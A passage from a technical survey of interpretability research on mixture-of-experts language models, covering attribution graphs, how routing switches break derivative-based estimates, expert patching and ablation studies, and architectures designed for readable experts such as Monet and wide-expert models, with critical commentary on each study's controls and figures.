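Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built attribution graphs for MoE models with neurons as the nodes. This keeps the experts visible, since every neuron belongs to one. They first inspected a few graphs by hand for two Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder-Next (which selects ten of 512 experts) and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (eight of 256). In many layers, one routed expert dominated, and its neurons seemed to share a theme. The shared expert's neurons were also important but mostly polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that a single expert may represent a feature as a combination of a few of its neurons, which would be a form of superposition.

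They then measured how concentrated influence was among the experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using 23 short prompts that included code, arithmetic, factual questions and text in other languages. For each layer, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons and calculated the Gini index, which is 0 if all experts have equal influence and close to 1 if one expert has nearly all of it. The average was 0.92, the same as if eight experts out of 100 had equal influence and the rest had none.

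Some concentration is inevitable, because most experts don't process a given token. To allow for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski divided each neuron's influence equally among the eight routed experts active on its token, which lowered the index to 0.62. In layers with at least 20 routed neurons in every graph, the same division lowered the index from 0.88 to 0.55. Among the routed experts alone, the top two held more than half of the influence.

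These figures are good evidence that the eight selected experts contribute unequally to a prediction, but an equal split is a weak baseline. The router weights the experts unequally, so we would expect their influence to differ even if their outputs were equally useful. A small number of neurons would also fall unevenly among eight experts by chance. A fairer baseline would assign each neuron at random to one of the active experts, with probabilities proportional to the routing weights.

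The routed experts also had less influence than the shared expert in most layers, and the graphs for the last few layers contained no routed neurons after the weakest nodes were dropped. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that routed experts may really matter less in some layers, or that there may be a problem with how attribution graphs measure influence. They call the whole investigation preliminary.

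### What a full circuit would include

A complete attribution graph for an MoE model would have to include features, routing decisions and shared experts together. With a dictionary on each expert, the layer's output can be written as

$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}(x)} g_i(x)\Big(\sum_f z_{i,f}(x)\,d_{i,f}\Big) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the shared expert's output, $z_{i,f}$ and $d_{i,f}$ are the strength and direction of feature $f$ in expert $i$, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionaries miss. An earlier feature can affect this output by changing the features inside an expert, the routing weights, or the set of selected experts $\mathcal{T}(x)$.

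Holding the routing weights fixed can hide a large part of a feature's effect. Suppose an expert has a routing weight of 0.6 and its output would raise the right answer's score by 5 at full weight, so it contributes 3. If an earlier feature increases the 5 to 6 and the weight to 0.7, the contribution rises by 1.2, to 4.2. An attribution graph with fixed weights would show an increase of only 0.6.

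Changes in which experts the router selects are harder to include in an attribution graph. Lasy and colleagues estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the router's choice of an expert, and these estimates could serve as the edges between features and routing decisions. But an attribution graph contains only what was active on one prompt. If removing a feature makes the router replace expert B with expert C, the graph does not show what C would have output. A researcher would need to run C as well, at least when the two experts' scores are close.

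The shared expert needs its own features, since an attribution graph without them could miss more than half of a layer's influence in Gemma 4. These features may be the easiest to learn because the shared expert processes every token, so it provides 16 times as much training data as an average routed expert. The graph would also need a way to merge duplicate features, or one concept that several experts represent could appear as several unrelated nodes.

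The number of features isn't an obvious obstacle. Dictionaries like those in *The Router Already Knows* would have about two million features across all 30 layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and circuit-tracer already supports a transcoder with 2.5 million for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error is more of a concern. In a dense model, a small error usually has a small effect on later layers, but in an MoE model it can also make a later router choose a different expert. Researchers who replace the experts with dictionaries would therefore have to check that later routers still choose the same experts and that the final prediction stays the same.

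## Removing, replacing and restoring experts

Editing an MoE model can change later routing, just as a reconstruction error can. This undermines some of the causal methods developed on dense models.

Suppose a layer runs one expert per token, always with a routing weight of 1. Expert P has a router score of 1.02 and expert Q has 1.00, so the layer runs P, which adds 2 to the score of the model's answer. Q would subtract 1. A researcher edits an earlier layer, which lowers P's router score by 0.03, to 0.99. The router now picks Q, and the answer's score falls by 3. If the edit had lowered P's router score by only 0.01, the answer's score would not have changed.

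A gradient doesn't capture this. It measures how fast the answer's score changes under a tiny change to P's router score. Here that rate is zero, because P keeps its weight of 1 until it loses its place. In a layer that runs eight experts, the weights shift gradually, so the gradient usually isn't zero. But it still contains no information about what Q would write, because the model never ran Q.

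### Natural and fixed routing

The edit lowers the answer's score by 3 if the later routers' selections can change in response (natural routing), but has no effect if the researcher keeps their original selections (fixed routing).

Natural routing shows what the edited model would do, which is what someone who wants to delete an expert needs to know. Fixed routing measures the edit's effect through the experts that originally ran, but it also forces the model into a state it would never reach by itself, in this case running P when Q has the higher score. The two tests are identical in a dense model.

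Studies also differ in which parts of the routing they hold fixed. Some fix only the choice of experts and let the routing weights change, while others fix the routing in the edited layer but not in later layers. The term "fixed-routing effect" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### How much the switches matter

Researchers often use derivatives to choose which edits to test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how badly routing disrupts this method. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B the same 158 multiple-choice questions from three difficult tests. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one in one, two or three layers. They measured how much this changed the gap between the logits of the correct answer and its strongest competitor.

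To predict that change from derivatives, one can imagine sliding gradually from the original experts' outputs, at $t=0$, to the replacements' outputs, at $t=1$. If $f(t)$ is the gap at each point, the simplest prediction is the slope at the start, $f'(0)$. A second-order prediction also allows for curvature:

$$f(1) - f(0) \approx f'(0) + \tfrac12 f''(0).$$

The strongest baseline splits the slide into five steps and repeats this calculation at each one, letting the routers choose afresh every time. Even so, it can miss the switches. If the routers change their selections at points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$ along the way, the true change is

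$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big],$$

where each term in the sum is the jump at one switch. Taking more steps brings the prediction closer to the integral but never adds the jumps. In the example with P and Q, the integral is 0 and the jump is −3, so even a thousand steps would predict no change.

To see how much of the error came from switching, Xu and colleagues took 24 of the questions and tested 32 combinations of two or three replacements on each. They ran every combination twice, once with natural routing and once with the later layers held to their original experts. In the second case, the routing weights could still change. All figures are in logits:

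| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the five-step baseline, natural routing | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Average error of the five-step baseline, fixed routing | 0.00025 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of the effect, natural routing | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of the effect, fixed routing | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two effects | 0.058 | 0.123 |

When later routing choices were held fixed, the error almost vanished, and it fell on every question. The effects kept over 90% of their average size, so smaller effects cannot explain most of the drop. Under natural routing, using 20 steps instead of five barely reduced the error on a subset of the combinations, from 0.05692 to 0.05691 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.115 to 0.113 in Gemma 4.

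Although the average sizes are similar, individual effects differ greatly. In Qwen3.6, fixing the routing changed the effect of a given combination by 0.058 on average, more than half the size of a typical effect. The baseline's error under natural routing is nearly equal to this change in both Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Derivatives apparently give the effect under fixed routing even when the researcher wants the effect under natural routing.

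Switches were also common, with at least one later layer changing its selection in 91.5% of the combinations in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma 4. On average, about three later layers changed their selection in Qwen3.6 and about two in Gemma 4. But the effects were small in absolute terms. A shift of 0.108 logits multiplies the odds between two answers by only 1.11, and one of 0.401 multiplies them by 1.49. Replacing two or three experts at one token would therefore change the model's answer only when the two options were already close.

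### Predicting the switches

Xu and colleagues also propose a correction, which works as follows:

1. Run the unmodified model and record every router's scores, along with the outputs of candidate experts, including ones that the router didn't select.
2. Use derivatives to estimate how each expert's output would affect later router scores and the final gap between the answers.
3. Go through the layers in order. Predict each router's new scores, apply its real selection rule, and pass on the effects of any switch to the layers after it.
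4. Do step 3 once with later choices free and once with them fixed, and add the difference to the second-order prediction.

The result is

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{second-order}} + S_{\text{natural}} - S_{\text{fixed}}.$$

In the example, the derivative part is 0, $S_{\text{natural}}$ is −3 and $S_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0, which gives the right answer. In a real model the prediction is approximate, because the recorded outputs come from the unmodified run and a replacement changes the inputs to later experts.

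Across all 158 questions, the correction lowered the five-step baseline's error by 60–63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22–47% in Gemma 4, depending on the test. The 47% reported in the abstract is the best of the three Gemma 4 results. The correction also helped find the most influential edits. When each method had to pick the five combinations with the largest effects out of 32, the baseline found 63% of them in Qwen3.6 and the corrected method found 79%. In Gemma 4, the correction raised the share from 78% to 83%, a gain about as large as its standard error.

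These gains depend heavily on numerical precision. The main experiments used 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier runs in a 16-bit format, which people usually use for these models, the correction reduced the error by only about 6% in Qwen3.6 and 14% in Gemma 4.

The correction is also far slower than the experiment it replaces. For the 32 combinations on one prompt in Qwen3.6, preparing the correction and computing the derivatives took about 112 seconds, while running the edited model took 2.3 seconds. For now, the paper is more useful for explaining why derivatives fail than as a practical tool. Its results also suggest that routing better explains the late arrival of attribution graphs, which rely on derivatives, than the late arrival of direct experiments on experts. Those experiments were always possible, and they run quickly on short prompts.

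### Restoring one expert's contribution

Lu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to study factual recall. They added noise to the subject's name in a prompt, then restored activations from a clean run, but only at the prompt's last token. For prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured the gap between the logits of the right answer, "Virginia", and a wrong one, "Milan".

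Within the layer whose restoration helped most, they defined an expert's contribution $c_e$ as the layer's output minus what the output would be without that expert. They then added the difference between the clean and noisy contributions,

$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noisy}}),$$

to the layer's output in the noisy run. They used 128 facts per model to choose the layer and the expert, and another 128 to test them. To qualify, an expert had to run on at least half of the first set, which ruled out experts that did well on only one or two facts.

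| Average recovery, in logits | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Mixtral, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert minus other selected experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, restoring expert 69 alone brought back 51.4% as much as restoring the whole layer. Several controls support the result:

- When Lu and colleagues compared expert 69 with the selected expert whose routing weight was closest, it still recovered 0.459 more. Scaling the two patches to the same length reduced this advantage to 0.188 but didn't remove it.
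- A patch from a different fact recovered −0.032, so what the expert writes depends on the fact.
- The recovery came mostly from raising the right answer (by 0.394) and much less from lowering the wrong one (by 0.069).
- The same expert came out on top in all 25 combinations of data split and qualifying threshold, and again when they left out whole types of fact while choosing it.

But 51.4% overstates the expert's importance. The noise had lowered the gap by about 5.7 logits, so the whole layer restored roughly 16% of the loss and expert 69 about 8%. Restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. Expert 69 was also the most helpful of the selected experts on only 53 of the 115 facts for which it could be ranked.

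Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also does not show that expert 69 stores facts. Layer 44 is near the end of a 48-layer model, and the expert's clean contribution is computed from a clean residual stream that may already contain the answer, so the expert could be passing on what earlier layers recalled. It also ran on 116 of the 128 test facts, a far larger share than the 6.25% of tokens that an average expert receives, so it may have a general role in completing this kind of sentence. The average recovery was largest, at 1.0 to 1.4 logits, for four kinds of fact about places, such as the location of a company's headquarters, and close to zero for genres of music or film. However, each of these averages covers only five to seven facts.

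In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert that the router had selected. Restoring both recovered as much as restoring the layer, which is almost true by definition, because the layer's output is the sum of two experts' contributions. The pair also recovered 0.303 more than the average of eight random pairs from the same layer. Random pairs are easy to beat, since at least four of the layer's eight experts were inactive in both the clean and the noisy run, so patches from those experts add nothing. A stricter test used the 70 facts for which the noise had changed the router's selection, and compared the pair from the clean run only with other pairs of experts that had been active in either run. The clean pair still recovered 0.176 more than the average alternative.

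All of these measurements hold routing fixed within the patched layer. When Lu and colleagues subtract an expert, the router doesn't select a replacement and the other weights stay the same. Their results therefore show how much an expert's clean contribution helps, but not how well the model would recall facts if the expert were deleted.

### Removing the experts a fact depends on

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, came closer to testing deletion. For each type of fact, they found the 100 neurons that most increased the probability of the right answer and ranked the routed experts by how many of these neurons they contained. Then they blocked the top ten, about 1% or less of each model's routed experts. Their description implies natural routing, since the router could select other experts in place of the blocked ones.

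They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. An answer counts 1 if the model ranks it first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, before and after | OLMoE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.60 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.68 |
| Colour of the inside of a fruit | 0.74, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.41 |
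| Category of an object | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.66 |

OLMoE lost more than Qwen1.5-MoE on four of the five types. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's resilience to its greater depth and its shared experts, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't separate these causes. On the fifth type, capitals, Qwen1.5-MoE lost more, dropping 44% compared with 24% for OLMoE. The abstract reports OLMoE's drop as 76%, but the table shows a fall to 0.76. The table also has no results for blocking ten random experts, so it doesn't show how much of the damage is specific to the chosen experts.

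In another test, they reduced the number of experts that run in every layer. Qwen1.5-MoE normally has the right answer among its top ten predictions for 85% of prompts. This fell to 82% with only the shared expert and the highest-ranked routed expert, and to 4% with only the shared expert and the second-ranked one. The highest-ranked experts are clearly essential when taken together across layers, but removing them all also changes the size of every layer's output. Chen and Yao's experiments with renormalization showed that such a change can do a lot of damage by itself.

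### From attention to expert selection

Li and colleagues also asked what determines which experts the router selects. The router's input is the residual stream, which includes the output of attention, so attention must have some influence. They tried to trace this influence to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sub-layer.

They report a correlation of 0.68 between attention heads and expert selection in Qwen1.5-MoE, but the paper's detailed results give this figure for a pair of experts, possibly because of a typing error. Their interventions are better evidence. Suppressing one head in layer 19 lowered the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing the model to use one expert in layer 20 brought performance back to 85% of its original level. If the head was still suppressed at that point,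 the forced expert made up for about half of the loss.

This suggests that the head affects recall partly by influencing which experts run. Results for other heads and experts would make this more convincing, because suppressing any important head might disturb the routing. A third analysis, based on gradients, attributes 28% of expert activation to specific heads. Its example is a route from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which can't be right as printed, because a layer can't affect an earlier one in the same forward pass.

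### Changing the router's scores

One can also intervene on the router itself. In their study of three older MoE models, Hu and colleagues added a perturbation of size 1 to an expert's router score and compared the model's predictions before ($P$) and after ($Q_i$) using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_i) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q_i(t)},$$

which is zero if nothing changes. They call the experts with the largest effects "driver experts". Driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers, and in tests of emotion recognition and general knowledge, words near the start of a sentence were the most likely to reach them.

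This measure combines two effects that the earlier experiments separated. A perturbation of 1 can change the weights of the selected experts or bring in a new expert. It is also a larger intervention in some models than in others. If one model's router scores typically differ by 0.5 and another's by 5, adding 1 will cause many more switches between experts in the first. DeepSeek-MoE had the most influential driver experts and Mixtral the least, but some of that difference could come from the scale of their scores.

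As a check, Hu and colleagues multiplied the driver experts' scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 before the softmax. On school mathematics, raising them increased Mixtral's accuracy from 80.1% to 82.1%, and lowering them reduced it to 75.2%. The other two models and the other two tests showed the same pattern. There are reasons to treat these numbers with care:

- The accuracies for raising driver experts in mathematics are identical to four decimal places, in all three models, to those for raising "domain experts", a group chosen by how often and how confidently the router selects them. The results for lowering the two groups differ, so they can't be the same experts. One row is probably a copying error.
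- Multiplying a negative score by 1.2 makes it lower, so the intervention raises an expert's weight only if its score is positive.
- The tables include no randomly chosen experts. Lowering the scores of any frequently used experts might do similar damage.

Hu and colleagues also cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues in which switching certain experts on or off changes a model's behaviour, including its safety behaviour.

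Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) used better controls and more models in *RouteVerify*. They gave nine MoE models 290 pairs of mathematical solutions and asked whether a particular step was correct. In each pair, one solution was correct and the other had an error at that step. While the model read one solution, they replaced its router scores with scores recorded from another solution, then let the router select experts by its usual rule. They measured how far this moved the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct".

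Patching the router scores in one layer, at the last token of the step, changed the set of selected experts in 35% of cases in OLMoE and up to 93% in Qwen3.6, but had only a tiny effect on the judgment. Even when the patch covered every token of the step, its effect was at most 5.9% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer. A residual patch does more because it replaces everything the model has computed so far about those tokens. Still, the low figure shows that the number of changed selections is a poor measure of how much the changes matter. When Du and colleagues patched the router scores in all layers at once, the effect grew to between 25% and 134% of the one-layer residual patch's effect.

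A patch could still have a large effect if it only disrupted the model's judgment. Suppose the model's preference for "incorrect" is +1 for the faulty solution and −1 for the correct one, and a patch pushes both to 0. Each judgment has moved towards the other solution's label, so the patch appears to have transferred the label when it only erased the difference. To rule this out, Du and colleagues kept the solution the same and compared patches from a correct step and a faulty step of another problem. In the example, both patches would give 0, so the difference between them would also be 0.

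With router scores from one layer, they could not distinguish the two patches in any of the nine models, and with router scores from all layers, they found a clear difference only in gpt-oss-20b. Residual-stream patches at a single layer gave a clear difference in eight models. Yet in all eight models that they probed, a simple classifier could tell correct steps from faulty ones from router scores alone, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. Router scores can therefore contain information about a token that has little effect on the model's judgment through routing. This is a problem for any study that infers an expert's role from routing patterns alone.

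## Training models to test or improve the readability of experts

Researchers who train their own models can control how the models differ, which is rarely possible with existing ones. Some have used toy models to study superposition, and others have built language models intended to have readable experts from the start.

### Superposition in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended Elhage, Hume and colleagues' toy models to experts. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The router sends the input to $k$ of $E$ experts, and each selected expert compresses the $n$ numbers into $m$ and then tries to recover them:

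$$\hat{x}^{e} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^{e})^{\top} W^{e} x + b^{e}\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model's output is the weighted sum of these reconstructions, and training reduces the squared error.

Column $i$ of $W^e$, written $W^e_i$, is the direction in which expert $e$ stores feature $i$. The share of a dimension that the feature has to itself is

$$D^e_i = \frac{\lVert W^e_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}^e_i \cdot W^e_j)^2},$$

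where $\hat{W}^e_i$ is the same direction with length 1. If an expert with one dimension stores a single feature as 1, the share is 1. If it stores two features, as 1 and −1, each has a share of ½. To compare whole models, Chaudhari and colleagues used the number of features per dimension,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is roughly the number of features that the expert stores and $p_e$ is how much the router uses it. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

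One experiment compared how 100 features were represented in a dense model with 20 dimensions and in three MoE models with the same total: 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, and 20 with 1. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. The router helps by limiting interference to features in the same expert. But the dense model reconstructed the inputs better at every level of feature sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

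The trend may come partly from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. For $k=5$, the probabilities add up to 5 but the weights add up to 1. If the calculation used the weights, dividing by $k$ would make the score a fifth of what it should be. The three MoE models have $k$ = 1, 2 and 5, so their scores would fall in the reported order even if superposition stayed the same.

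This experiment also kept $k/E$ between 20% and 25%, so it tests the effect of more experts, not of sparser routing. A second experiment made routing sparser by raising the number of equal-sized experts from one to two or three while running only one. Superposition fell again. In the dense model, small changes in a feature's importance or rarity could switch it abruptly between being ignored, sharing a direction and having its own. With more experts, these transitions became gradual. But adding experts also added dimensions. Three experts with one dimension each have room for three features without sharing, so the extra space could explain the result.

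### Which features an expert gets

The router's starting values strongly affected which features each expert stored. In a model with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues set the router so each expert started with one feature. Each expert ended up storing that feature, and no other, without interference. When the first expert instead started with the five most important features, it stored four of them without interference, while the other experts stored none of theirs that way.

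In a larger test, they trained 100 models from random starting values and another 100 with features assigned to experts in advance. Each model had 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. On average, an expert stored 0.7 features cleanly in the first group and 1.0 in the second. In both groups, most of each expert's ten dimensions therefore went to features in superposition.

Features can't be assigned this way in a language model, because its router receives a residual stream that may already hold features in superposition, and nobody has a complete list of them. The toy router receives each feature as a separate number. The toy features also occur independently, unlike topics and grammar in text. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it doesn't interfere with others, even when single neurons respond to several features. For example, two features with directions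 (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting slightly closer to language. They proved that a one-layer MoE Transformer can store each kind of fact, such as which country a city is in, in its own expert. They then trained such models on artificial sentences built from a public database of facts. Ordinary training spread each kind of fact over many experts, with or without load balancing. The facts were clearly divided among experts only when an extra loss trained the router to match each kind of fact to an assigned expert. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, so in this setting the experts could be made more readable with little loss of accuracy.

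### A quarter of a million experts per layer

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts per layer. They argued that conventional MoE models have so few experts that each must cover unrelated concepts.

Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet, an expert has 16 neurons and about 65,500 weights, so a full set would need 17 billion weights per layer. Monet instead assembles each expert from two interchangeable halves. In the simpler of its two versions, the layer stores 512 input halves $U_i$ and 512 output halves $V_j$, and expert $(i,j)$ is

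$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned constants. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs but only 1,024 halves, with about 34 million weights. In general, $N$ experts need $2\sqrt{N}$ halves, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. Two routers score the halves separately, and an expert's routing weight is the product of the two results. If the input half has a weight of 0.6 and the output half has 0.5, the expert's weight is 0.3.

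The experts share weights to save parameters, so they aren't independent. All 512 experts with the same input half contain identical neurons and differ only in their output weights. A researcher can block one pair of input and output halves, but deleting that expert's weights would also damage 1,022 others.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models of nearly the same size, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The better version of Monet splits each expert's neurons into two groups instead of separating input from output. Its average score on eight tests was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below that of the dense models with no worked examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points below with five.

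They also compared Monet with public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a dense model. Replacing the FFN outputs with the SAEs' reconstructions lowered the model's average score from 57.1% to 47.3%, and replacing the residual stream lowered it to 33.7%, close to chance. These drops are large, but people who use SAEs only to interpret a model don't have to run it on the reconstructions.

### Removing knowledge from Monet

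To test whether experts hold separate knowledge, Park and colleagues divided MMLU into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its average routing weight there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. About a third of all experts met this threshold for some subject. Blocking a subject's experts lowered accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points (2.7 on average) and changed accuracy in any other subject by at most 2.4 points.

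These drops are small partly because the model answered only about 35% of the questions correctly to begin with, and guessing gives 25%. Some categories also have few questions. Engineering has 145, so its 4.1-point drop amounts to six answers.

Removing programming languages from a version trained on code gave clearer results. The score here is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

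| Language removed | Experts blocked | Change in that language (points) | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 64,619 | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | 81,945 | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 48,621 | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | −26.6 | −1.1 |

This is good evidence that groups of experts have separate functions. But the groups are huge, and JavaScript, which had by far the largest group, had the smallest drop. Blocking the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to toxic output in at least one of 25 attempts from 93% to 77%, while average performance on other tests stayed the same.

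The comparisons with other models are weaker. When Park and colleagues suppressed SAE features for one subject in Gemma 2, accuracy fell by similar amounts in every subject. They attribute this to reconstruction error. In OLMoE, no expert met the twofold rule for any subject, so they removed the most active expert for each subject instead.

The evidence that single Monet experts are readable is mostly selected examples. Park and colleagues present one expert as responding to "Bay" in place names and another as responding to it in "Bayesian". But seven of the ten passages shown for the first expert are about "Water", as in "San Diego County Water Authority". Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had no quantitative test of the experts' descriptions.

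### Experts with a single neuron

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* uses the smallest possible experts. Each is a single neuron that reads one direction and writes one direction. The models are small, with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The router places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

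The researchers call these experts monosemantic by construction, but after looking at the ten vocabulary entries that each expert most promotes, they judged 65% of the 8,192 experts to be moderately polysemantic. They judged about 15% to be clear specialists, for example in European capitals or number words. An expert can write in a single direction and still be polysemantic. Many neurons in older dense models such as GPT-2 are polysemantic, even though they also read one direction and write one.

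Removing an expert could still have a large effect. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", deleting the highest-weighted expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. In another test, blocking an expert associated with time lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking one associated with places lowered that of place words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

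Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a poor control because the model runs at most 12 of 1,024 experts per layer, so a random expert would almost never have been active. A better control would block another expert that the router had selected.

The paper does not use a dense model or an SAE as a baseline. An otherwise similar model with an ordinary router had a perplexity of 32.8, compared with 33.9 for the model with the geometric router, and researchers could steer it in much the same way. The geometric router's main advantage is therefore that it makes experts easier to find.

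*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) presents MoE-X, a design that focuses on the neurons inside an expert rather than shrinking the expert. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as using wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that favours sparse activity. A ReLU neuron is exactly zero when it is off, whereas the Swish neurons in most current models are rarely exactly zero. Even a large expert might be manageable to read if few of its neurons are active on any token.

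### Separate places to write

In a standard MoE layer, every selected expert can write to every coordinate of the output, so the sum mixes their contributions. *Mixture of Wide Experts* prevents this by giving each expert its own coordinates. In the final language models, each layer has 768 experts with eight neurons each. The router selects 38 experts, each of which reads the whole residual stream but writes only one number.

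The researchers trained this design, a dense model and a standard MoE model with the same number of equally wide experts, each twice and on 10 billion tokens. All three use nearly the same amount of computation per token. A language model then described each output coordinate from 20 passages and rated how well the description fit 20 others. If $r$ is this rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate, the specificity score is

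$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}.$$

| | Dense | Standard MoE | Wide experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (millions) | 104 | 364 | 274 |
| Loss on test text | 2.452 | 2.220 | 2.417 |
| Specificity of the model's own coordinates | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity of random directions | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |
| Specificity of SAE features | 0.489 | not tested | 0.556 |

The wide experts' coordinates scored about as well as SAE features from the dense model and didn't require training a dictionary. But the wide-expert model predicted text much worse than the standard MoE model, with a difference in loss equivalent to 22% higher perplexity.

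Correcting for vague descriptions made a large difference. Before the correction, descriptions fit the standard MoE model slightly better (0.630) than the wide-expert model (0.601). But descriptions borrowed from other experts scored 0.495 in the standard model and only 0.162 in the wide-expert model. Earlier labelling tests that don't measure vagueness this way could therefore overrate standard experts.

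The test examined coordinates of the experts' summed output, so the standard model's low score doesn't show that its experts are unreadable. A fairer test would rank passages by each expert's own output, as Herbst and colleagues do. An artificial task with 32 hidden causes supports this distinction between experts and output coordinates. The routers in both MoE designs selected experts by cause to about the same degree, but individual output coordinates followed single causes more closely in the wide-expert design.

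The coordinates could also help control the model. The researchers stored seven values from one example of a refusal and added them whenever a detector flagged a request as hazardous. The next word then began a refusal for 99 of 100 requests about building explosives and for 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure produced only two refusals to hazardous requests in the dense model. The test covers one kind of request and only the next word, so it doesn't show that the model would complete a refusal.

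### Small-scale reports

*Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent attempt to build on Monet. The author trained models with fewer than a billion parameters for less than 24 hours on one or two chips. Groups of tiny experts specialized in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. The author says the project hasn't yet shown that single experts are monosemantic, and the post gives no measurements, so it is only weak evidence that the approach works.

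According to a comment on the post, training any such design can hide meanings in combinations of experts. One expert alone might stand for "dog", another alone for "cat", and both together for "bird". Each would seem fairly easy to interpret by itself, but a description of either would miss "bird". The post's model can use up to 12 experts per layer, so many such combinations are possible.

The author suggests checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. Experts that pass this test could still each have a single meaning, as experts for "dog" and "vet" would also be active together. A researcher would also have to check whether the pair has an effect that the two experts' separate effects don't predict.

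### The cost of many small experts

These designs risk giving up the efficiency that made MoE models popular. Chips handle small experts less efficiently than large ones, and a router with more experts has more scores to compute. Memory is also a problem. Park and colleagues calculate that PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts, would add 103 billion parameters to a model with 1.3 billion active parameters if each layer had a million experts.

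Monet solves the memory problem but not the computation problem. Sending each token to its own selection from 262,144 assembled experts is impractical, so Monet runs all the halves on every token and gives most of them a weight of zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter version uses about 8% more computation than the dense model. Choosing experts separately in every layer would raise that to 29%, so Park and colleagues reused each choice for four layers, with almost no effect on test scores. By contrast, a standard MoE model with the same total number of parameters would need much less computation than a dense one.

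*Mixture of Wide Experts* provides better evidence that hundreds of tiny experts aren't inherently slow. With specially written software, its model with 768 small experts per layer processed text at 97.7% of the speed of a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. The measurement covers only a small model on one chip and excludes training. The standard MoE model in the same study also had 768 small experts and had the lowest loss, so the drop in quality seems to come from restricting where experts write rather than from making them small.

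Interpreting a standard model also takes extra work, because someone has to train dictionaries for it and accept their errors. Whether a more readable model is worth 8% more computation or a 22% higher perplexity depends on its use. The increase in perplexity is probably too large for a developer competing on quality.

### Are standard experts too few and too large?

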